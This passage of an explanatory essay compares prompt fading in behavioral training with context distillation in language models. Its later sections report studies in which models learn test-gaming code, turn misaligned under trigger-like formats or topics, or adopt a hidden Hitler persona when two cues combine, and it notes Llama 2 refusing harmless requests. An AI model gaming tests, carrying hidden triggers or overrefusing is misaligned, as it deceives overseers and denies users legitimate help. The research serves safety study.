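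The proof relies on a function built into the network that turns even sums into 0 and odd sums into 1. The network therefore only has to learn which bits to add up, and with each step removed it learns to add one more. This shows that removing steps one by one can be enough, but not that they have to be removed in order, and the mixed-order experiment suggests they don't. Mixed order probably works because the easiest examples stay in the training data throughout. The network can learn those first, which makes the next ones learnable, so it may still go through the stages in order when the examples are mixed.

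But mixing doesn't always work. Yang, Zhao and colleagues report that randomly dropping their bias during training worked less well than fading it gradually. One possible reason is that the parity mixture included every intermediate amount of help, so there was always a problem only slightly harder than the ones the network could already solve. An aid that is either on or off has no intermediate levels.

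### What can go wrong when the steps disappear

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total that restarts from zero when it reaches a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. At first the models wrote the total after each input, and later they had to give only the final total. Across three versions of this task, gradually removing the written totals from the beginning worked about a third of the time, while removing them just as gradually from the end never worked.

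The researchers suggest that this is because removal from the end changes the position at which the model has to do the hardest calculation, while removal from the beginning does not. Schreibman and Charlop's results with autistic children also depended on which stimulus changed first.

Even successful models became less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. They had trained on numbers drawn evenly, and when tested on sequences with more large numbers, their accuracy fell as they wrote fewer of the totals. Models that still wrote every total did well. A test on familiar inputs could therefore suggest full transfer even though the written steps still help on other inputs.

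Mixed order had an advantage over ordered removal. With an extra token specifying how long its answer should be, a single model could answer directly or write every step, and it did better on unfamiliar inputs when it wrote the steps. The model trained with ordered removal didn't recover this ability. A developer may prefer to keep a prompt that works when needed, even if the model can usually manage without it.

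### Instructions that worked best when they stayed

Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, found that removing help during training made their agents worse, even though the agents had to work without it afterward. The agents handled customer service requests, such as changing a flight. The help was an instruction to use one of several strategies that are often reasonable: answering at once, asking a question first, confirming what the customer wants, or reporting progress while working.

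The instruction was meant to make the agent's attempts comparable. As with the skill-file agents, training strengthens the attempts that score above the average for the same request. Another language model assigns part of the score, and it may give some strategies higher scores regardless of how well the agent carries them out.

Suppose two attempts are equally good, but the judge gives 0.8 to the direct answer and 0.6 to the one that starts with a question. The average is 0.7, so training makes direct answers more likely and questions less likely. If the instruction makes every attempt start with a question, the differences in score reflect how well the agent asked and what it did next.

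The researchers compared keeping the instructions throughout training with two ways of leaving them out. The last row shows a similar training method without any strategy instructions.

| Instructions during training | Overall average | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always present | 29.6 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 31.6 |
| Left out more and more often | 27.3 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
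| Left out 20% of the time | 27.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Never present | 24.2 | 33.5 | 29.4 | 27.7 |

τ-bench and τ²-bench test customer service agents, and the overall average also includes two tests not shown. Keeping the instructions was clearly best for customer service, but both kinds of removal gave slightly better reasoning scores. The two removal schedules differ by only 0.3 points overall and swap places on τ²-bench, so their ranking means little.

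Tong and colleagues argue that removing the instructions makes the comparisons noisier. If p is the chance that the instruction is missing, then in their simplified theory the noise is proportional to

variance within a strategy + p × variance between strategies

Gradual removal raises p over time, so training gets noisier. The researchers estimated that, without instructions, the variance between strategies was about 0.42 times the variance within them. Leaving out 20% of the instructions would then add only about 8% to the noise, which seems too little to lower the τ-bench score by 12 points. But the estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 3, so we can't tell from it whether noise is the main reason for the drop.

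The agents that always had instructions during this training didn't seem to need them later. Across the customer service tests, they averaged 41.7 without an instruction, 39.9 with a suitable one and 39.6 with a random one. Their residual dependence was about −2 points, compared with 13 for the *SKILL0* agent trained with a permanent limit of six skill files. A skill file can do part of the agent's work, whereas a strategy instruction only selects among things the agent can already do.

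### Web addresses dropped near the end of training

Sudden removal can also be enough. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, placed before its text. The address indicates what kind of text follows, such as an encyclopedia article or a joke. For the last 10% of training, they left out all the addresses at once.

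A model with 1.6 billion parameters that stopped seeing addresses before the end of training averaged 56.7% on ten sets of questions without an address, compared with 55.7% for a model that had never seen one. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%. A model that had addresses until the end of training did worse than the ordinary model when tested without them. On one set of science questions, it scored 72.4%, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary model.

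The last 10% of training was therefore enough to undo the harm from relying on addresses while keeping some of their benefit. But the addresses still had some control over the model's output. When the researchers put a suitable invented address, such as factquizmaster.com, before the test questions, the average rose to 57.2%. The same addresses raised the ordinary model's score by only 0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence for a remaining dependence of half a point is tentative. Putting Wikipedia's address first also reduced the toxicity of the model's writing more than it did for the ordinary model.

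*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a drawback that could be missed in an average across tasks. In experiments with artificial languages, models trained with metadata labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden characteristics of a text from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the two did about equally well. This looks like blocking, because when a label already identifies the kind of text, training puts less pressure on the model to learn to recognize it from the first few words.

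### When gradual removal helped

Gradual removal was most useful when the learner couldn't learn the task without help. Training without the aid made almost no progress on associative recall, parity and long multiplication, and gradual removal produced the largest gains on these tasks. On linear regression, a network could learn without the bias, so fading it added little. Language models can also learn from ordinary text without web addresses, which may be why removing the addresses all at once worked.

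This may also explain why Terrace's pigeons could learn the lines after an abrupt switch. They could learn from rewards and errors and keep training until they reached the standard. A network that gets no useful signal from its errors may still be at chance when its training ends.

The aid also has to supply part of what the learner should eventually work out alone. Parity hints and written multiplication steps do this, so removing them pushes the network to learn the missing calculation. The strategy instructions in *ARC* mainly improved the training signal, and there was little to gain from weakening them before training ended.

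Finally, a slower schedule can leave too little time to practice without help. When Yang, Zhao and colleagues stretched the fade across the whole of training, so that the gate reached zero only at the end, accuracy without the bias was 61.7%, about 12 points lower than with the shorter fade. Accuracy with the bias back on was 79.2%, a residual dependence of 17.5 points. A trainer with a fixed amount of time therefore has to balance the size of each reduction against the time left for practice without help.

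## The two procedures side by side

Terrace's pigeons and Askell and colleagues' language models differed in almost every way, so their scores can't show which procedure transfers more control. Comparing what each procedure does to the learner is more useful, though this comparison is still an inference from separate experiments.

| | Prompt fading | Context distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the learner see the prompt during training? | Yes, together with the natural cue, until the last step | No, only the teacher does |
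| What supplies the correct response? | The learner, with the prompt's help | The teacher's probabilities for each token |
| What feedback follows? | A reward for a correct response, and usually nothing for an error | The difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's |
| Does removal have steps? | Yes | No, the context is missing from the start |
| What is left to take over control? | The natural cue, and anything else that was always there, such as the room or the instructor | The user's message, including its topic and format |

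The table describes the basic form of each procedure. Its columns differ in how the trainer arranges the training, not in the kind of learner. The language-model agents that lost their skill files in stages therefore fit the fading column better, because they had the help in their input and learned from rewards.

Fading proceeds in steps because only correct responses earn rewards, so the trainer has to weaken the prompt slowly enough for the learner to keep responding correctly. In distillation, the student can learn without responding correctly, because the teacher's probabilities show what the response should have been. A reward for a 200-token answer is a single number. Askell and colleagues' method instead supplies 51 target probabilities at each position, or 10,200 in all, and a parent can't give a child comparable feedback.

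Control sometimes passes to something other than what the trainer intended. In *An example of discovery research involving the transfer of stimulus control* (2005), Tiger and colleagues taught preschool children to ask for attention only when a signal showed that it was available. When the experimenters removed the signals, the children mostly kept asking at the right times. Further tests suggested that control had passed to the attention itself. Presumably, the children could tell whether to keep asking by whether they got an answer.

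A distilled model has less of this, because its weights normally stay fixed once people are using it. A user's complaint can change the rest of a conversation, but it doesn't train the model for the next one.

### How a visible prompt slows learning

In fading, the learner sees the prompt and the natural cue together, so the prompt can block learning about the cue, as Fields's probes showed in pigeons. This kind of blocking can't happen in distillation, because the student never sees the context. The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect the same difference in language models.

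Language models usually learn by reducing a loss called cross-entropy. If tᵢ is the target probability of token i and pᵢ is the probability the model gives it, the loss is

L = −Σ tᵢ ln pᵢ

When the training text contains the correct token, that token's target probability is 1 and every other token's is 0. In distillation, the targets are the teacher's probabilities. The cross-entropy then differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant, so both losses change the weights in the same way.

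The model gets its probabilities from raw scores zᵢ by the formula pᵢ = e^zᵢ ÷ Σⱼ e^zⱼ. Putting this into the loss, and using the fact that the targets add up to 1, gives

L = −Σ tᵢ zᵢ + ln Σⱼ e^zⱼ

The slope of the loss with respect to one score is then

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

Each difference is the predicted probability minus the target. To find how much to change a weight, the computer multiplies these differences by the weight's effect on the scores. If all the differences are close to zero, no weight changes much, whatever else is in the input.

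Suppose a task has two possible answers and the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by s. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Let s be the sum of a contribution from the prompt, which starts at 4.6, and one from the natural cue, which starts at zero. Initially, the probability of the right answer is 0.99 with the prompt and 0.5 without it.

If each training trial raises the contribution of every cue present by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer, the natural cue gains about 0.01 on the first trial with the prompt, compared with 0.5 without it. After 100 trials with the prompt, the natural cue alone would produce the right answer with a probability of about 63%, nearly the same as the 62% reached after a single trial without the prompt.

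These numbers are invented, and a real network combines its cues in a more complicated way. But the calculation has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner formula, except that the model never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so the prompt slows learning about the cue but doesn't stop it.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. When an agent succeeds at every attempt because of its skill files, training has as little to strengthen as when it always fails.

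Leaving out the context can also make learning harder. A visible prompt can make a problem easy enough to learn, as the parity hints did, but a student without one has to find the whole solution at once. Snell and colleagues' larger model, for example, learned little addition from the teacher's answers alone, even though it had no written steps in view to block its learning. Distillation therefore has an advantage when the student can readily learn the response and the main danger is that it will rely on the prompt instead. These conditions seem more likely to hold for a tone of voice or a fact than for a long calculation.

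### When training with a prompt carries over

The worked example gives the prompt and the natural cue separate strengths. In a language model, the same weights process both, so changing the weights while the prompt is present can also affect what the model does without it. This could make blocking much less of a problem.

Developers who use inoculation prompting count on most of this not happening. When their training examples contain a bad habit as well as something useful, they add an instruction that asks for the bad habit, then leave it out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the trained model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Because the prompt already accounted for the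 Spanish, training did little to make it a general habit, but nothing in the prompt accounted for the capitals. The researchers also taught a smaller model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." Used in place of the direct instruction, this prompt worked about as well, but a prompt that the model had learned to associate with capitals ("You are Alice") had a weaker effect. The result with the Bob prompt is similar to vom Saal's experiment, in which earlier training with a color reduced what pigeons learned about a tone.

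A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), *Inoculation Prompting*, includes a formula for how much carries over:

change without the prompt = k × (level in the training examples − level the prompt already produces)

The number k is the fraction of a change learned with the prompt that also appears without it. In another invented example, the training examples show a trait at 90 on a scale of 100, and the original model shows it at 10 without the prompt and 80 with it. Training with the prompt has to add only 10 points, so even if k is 1, the unprompted level rises only to 20. If a weaker prompt raises the original model only to 40, training has to add 50 points, and with k still at 1 the unprompted level rises to 60.

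In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues found that k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes. The same model also did the scoring, so this isn't strong evidence. If the result is right, nearly everything learned with the prompt carries over, but the prompt still prevents most of the transfer because it leaves little to learn. This is also a reason to expect fading to help, since a weaker prompt leaves more to learn.

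Another of their results doesn't fit the formula. They trained Qwen 2 on programs that passed the one test shown in the question but didn't solve the problem in general. Instructions to write such programs had no effect on the original model, so by the formula they shouldn't have prevented any transfer. But a model trained with these instructions wrote fewer such programs afterward than one trained without them. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as using only lowercase letters, were much less effective. Perhaps the model learned during training to connect the behavior with an instruction that described it. If so, a prompt can come to control a behavior during training even if it had no control over it before.

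### What the distillation loss leaves out

A distilled model can also fall short, for a different reason. Its loss is an average over the training inputs:

L = Σ (share of training inputs that are x) × D_KL( teacher given C and x ‖ student given x )

The loss does not depend on how the student responds to an input that never occurs in training, though training on similar inputs usually has some influence on that response.

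Suppose a clothing store distills a system prompt that tells its assistant to ask for an order number before discussing a refund. All the training messages are emails about clothes. One student asks for the number whenever somebody wants a refund, and another asks only when the request is in an email about clothes. Both match the teacher perfectly in training, so they have the same loss. A real example is Snell and colleagues' student that mostly ignored its task number.

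Experiments with ordinary training on written answers show how narrow this control can be. Earlier work had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the format of the code examples, it gave such answers to 22.3% of the same questions.

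The topic of a prompt can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. The model had learned to add poison to fish recipes and had also become somewhat more likely to misbehave when the subject was the sea.

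None of these models learned by context distillation, so they are only an analogy. A student that learns a teacher's probabilities on varied text may come under less narrow control than a model trained on a few thousand recipes. Askell and colleagues mostly used ordinary text, which covers far more topics and formats than a set of customer emails. But a developer who generates practice questions for one purpose can easily produce questions that share a style, and testing the student on more questions of that kind won't show whether the style has come to control its answers.

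On-policy training may help somewhat, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the questions can be as narrow as before. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. They then restored this prompt and asked general questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. A similar comparison showed a large improvement for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

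The loss also doesn't measure how the student behaves when the context is restored, so a student can match the teacher perfectly in training and still change its behavior once the context is back. This may be why some students improved with the context restored, while the Llama 2 chat model refused more harmless requests when its safety prompt was added again.

### Testing cues alone and together

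Both procedures need a test beyond removing the prompt. If a girl washes her hands when she sees mud, without her father telling her to, he may think the mud now controls her behavior. But she may do so only at the kitchen sink, or only when he is in the room, even if he says nothing. He would have to vary the mud, the place and his own presence separately.

Halle and Holt (1991), in *Assessing stimulus control in natural settings*, did something similar with four young adults with moderate intellectual disability who were learning to include "please" in requests at school. The researchers chose four stimuli that were present during training. Before and after training, they tested each one by keeping it the same and varying the other three. If no single stimulus was enough to produce "please", they tested pairs.

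One of the four people said "please" in response to a single stimulus, and two did so only in response to pairs of stimuli. If the researchers had tested only one stimulus at a time, they would have found no control for those two. The fourth began saying "please" before training started, so Halle and Holt couldn't study the effect of training on that person. They point out that knowing which stimuli matter can help a trainer get a new response to occur elsewhere.

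Their order of testing also saves trials. Four stimuli have 16 possible combinations, including none of them, but testing the four single stimuli and then, if necessary, the six pairs takes at most ten kinds of trial. However, if a response needed three stimuli at once, these tests would make it appear that the stimuli didn't control it.

Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research on behavior, describes an experiment in which five people with intellectual disabilities learned to put a token in a slot when they heard the name of a reward and saw a red light flashing in the slot. In a single test, the experimenters said the name without the light, and three of the five didn't respond. These three then went through a fading program to bring their responses under the control of the spoken name.

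A test can also show that a learner needs only part of the original situation. In another experiment described on Behaviorist Book Club, three people with severe intellectual disability learned, through delayed prompts, to ask for snacks shown in groups of three. All of them asked for snacks they could see. Two people often asked for a missing snack when the other two snacks were present, and one asked for snacks when none were in sight. A test with no snacks present would have suggested that two of them could ask only for snacks they could see.

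Transfer to a new setting has to be tested in that setting. Rincover and Koegel (1975), in *Setting generality and stimulus control in autistic children*, taught each of ten children a new behavior in a treatment room and then tested it in an unfamiliar place. Four showed no transfer, and the researchers analyzed stimulus control for each of them to find out why. A probe in the treatment room could not have shown this difference, since all ten children had learned the behavior there.

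A combination of cues can also control a language model's behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. The questions all contained an unusual formatting instruction, and the system prompt instructed the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, they asked the models their names. With only the formatting instruction, seven of the ten models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With both cues, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models the researchers kept for the analysis. Without the formatting instruction, they found no unusual behavior. A developer who tested either cue alone could easily have missed the problem.

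### A test grid for a distilled model

The harness experiment tested each model at every level of support. To test a distilled model fully, a developer would also have to vary the cues in the messages. In the clothing store example, the cues are the refund request, which is the natural one, and the email format and clothing topic, which all the practice messages happened to share. The developer could replace the emails about clothes with chat messages about electronics.

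The table shows how often each model asks for an order number. All the numbers are invented percentages.

| Training cues in the message | Original without context | Original with context | Student without context | Student with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund request, email, clothes | 10 | 92 | 90 | 95 |
| Refund request, email | 10 | 91 | 82 | 94 |
| Refund request, clothes | 10 | 90 | 60 | 93 |
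| Refund request only | 10 | 90 | 35 | 92 |
| Email, clothes | 2 | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Email only | 2 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| Clothes only | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

On messages like those in training, the share transferred is (90 − 10) ÷ (92 − 10), or 98%, and residual dependence is 5 points. A developer who tested only these messages would probably be satisfied. For a refund request in a chat about electronics, the share transferred is (35 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 31%, and residual dependence is 57 points. The context still controls the student's responses in cases where the practice messages didn't prepare it to work without the context.

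The bottom half covers messages that don't ask for a refund. When these are emails about clothes, the student asks for an order number 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the original model with the context. Adding a refund request to such emails raises the rate by 50 points in the student (from 40% to 90%) and by 87 points in the original model with the context (from 5% to 92%). The format and topic have taken over some of the control that the request should have. Restoring the context reduces the student's rate of unnecessary questions from 40% to 12%, so in this case the context helps suppress a response as well as produce one.

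The developer would need 16,000 replies to base each of the 32 scores on 500 messages, which would give each score a margin of error of at most about 4 points. The test wouldn't change the model, as long as nobody trained it on the results. Testing a child on each of the eight combinations, with and without the prompt, would take 320 trials even at 20 trials each, and rewarding correct responses would teach the child during the test. An instructor would do better to follow Halle and Holt and start with the few cues most likely to matter.

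Developers could also use the grid to compare the two procedures. They would train three copies of one model on the same messages, with the same teacher and the same number of updates. The first copy would train without the context, the second with a context that shrinks in steps, and the third with the full context throughout. The third should learn nothing, since it would match the teacher from the start. If the blocking argument is right, the second should learn slowly until the context is short enough to lose some of its effect, while the first should start learning at once. If the second still ended up handling refund requests in unfamiliar formats better than the first, developers would have a good reason to fade a context instead of leaving it out from the start.
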